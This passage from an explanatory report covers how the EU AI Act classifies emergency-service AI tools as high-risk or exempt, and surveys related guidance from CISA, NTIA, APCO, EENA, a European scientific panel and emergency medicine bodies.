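| In the category but exempt | A tool that interprets flood risk in advance, for analysts and a commander to confirm; a display of casualties' locations and body temperatures that doesn't rank them |

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the decisions. The Commission gives the example of a system that flags life-threatening calls in a waiting queue, which is high-risk even though the call-taker makes every decision. However, a small difference in what a tool does can change its classification. A wildfire tool that recommends where to send crews is high-risk, while one that prepares information for the same decision may be exempt.

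The law classifies systems by their intended purpose, not by how much they can hallucinate. A transcription tool that turns "Hill Road" into "Mill Road" could send an ambulance to the wrong address, but the draft guidelines put transcription outside the category. An assistant that drafts flood alerts also seems to fall outside it, because it doesn't sort emergency calls or dispatch anyone. A general chatbot that tells a resident there is no warning probably falls outside it too.

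Other parts of the act apply sooner. Its transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content, have applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes. Organizations that use AI must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. For an emergency office, that could include practice in spotting an outdated shelter count.

### Guidance from governments and professional bodies

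American federal guidance treats AI in emergency call centers as decision support. CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, advises centers to evaluate how AI would affect their security, resilience and ability to work with other systems before they adopt it. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, also calls AI a "decision-support tool", but promotes it for automating the initial detection and triage of calls. The EU would classify such a system as high-risk.

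Detailed professional standards are still in development. In October 2025, APCO International announced a standard on best practices for AI in emergency communications centers, covering training, cybersecurity, and legal and ethical questions, but it has not announced a finished text. Centers can already use the revised quality-assurance standard that APCO developed with the National Emergency Number Association, which includes expanded guidance on AI and automation (APCO International, *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance*, 2025). In Europe, the emergency number association EENA tested tools from four companies with emergency call centers from eight countries and published recommendations in its *AI Special Project Report* (2024).

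Advice for emergency managers is more general. A panel of scientists advising the European Commission called for human control and for recognition of AI's limits in new or morally complex situations, according to ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach* (2025). PEASEC, a research group with a member on the panel, reports that the panel found AI most promising for standardized, data-heavy tasks in recurring disasters. The panel also recommended a formal technical assessment of the risks of crisis-management tools, according to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*. Such an assessment would be more useful if it tested each task separately, since a tool that translates alerts well may still recommend the wrong road.

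In ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), a group of emergency medicine organizations takes a firmer position, insisting that physicians keep authority over patient care decisions and that AI must not replace clinical judgment. This clearly rules out a system that treats patients on its own authority. It gives less guidance on choosing between a draft with three marked blanks and a finished draft that needs only a signature, although a tired official is much more likely to notice a missing location in the draft with blanks.
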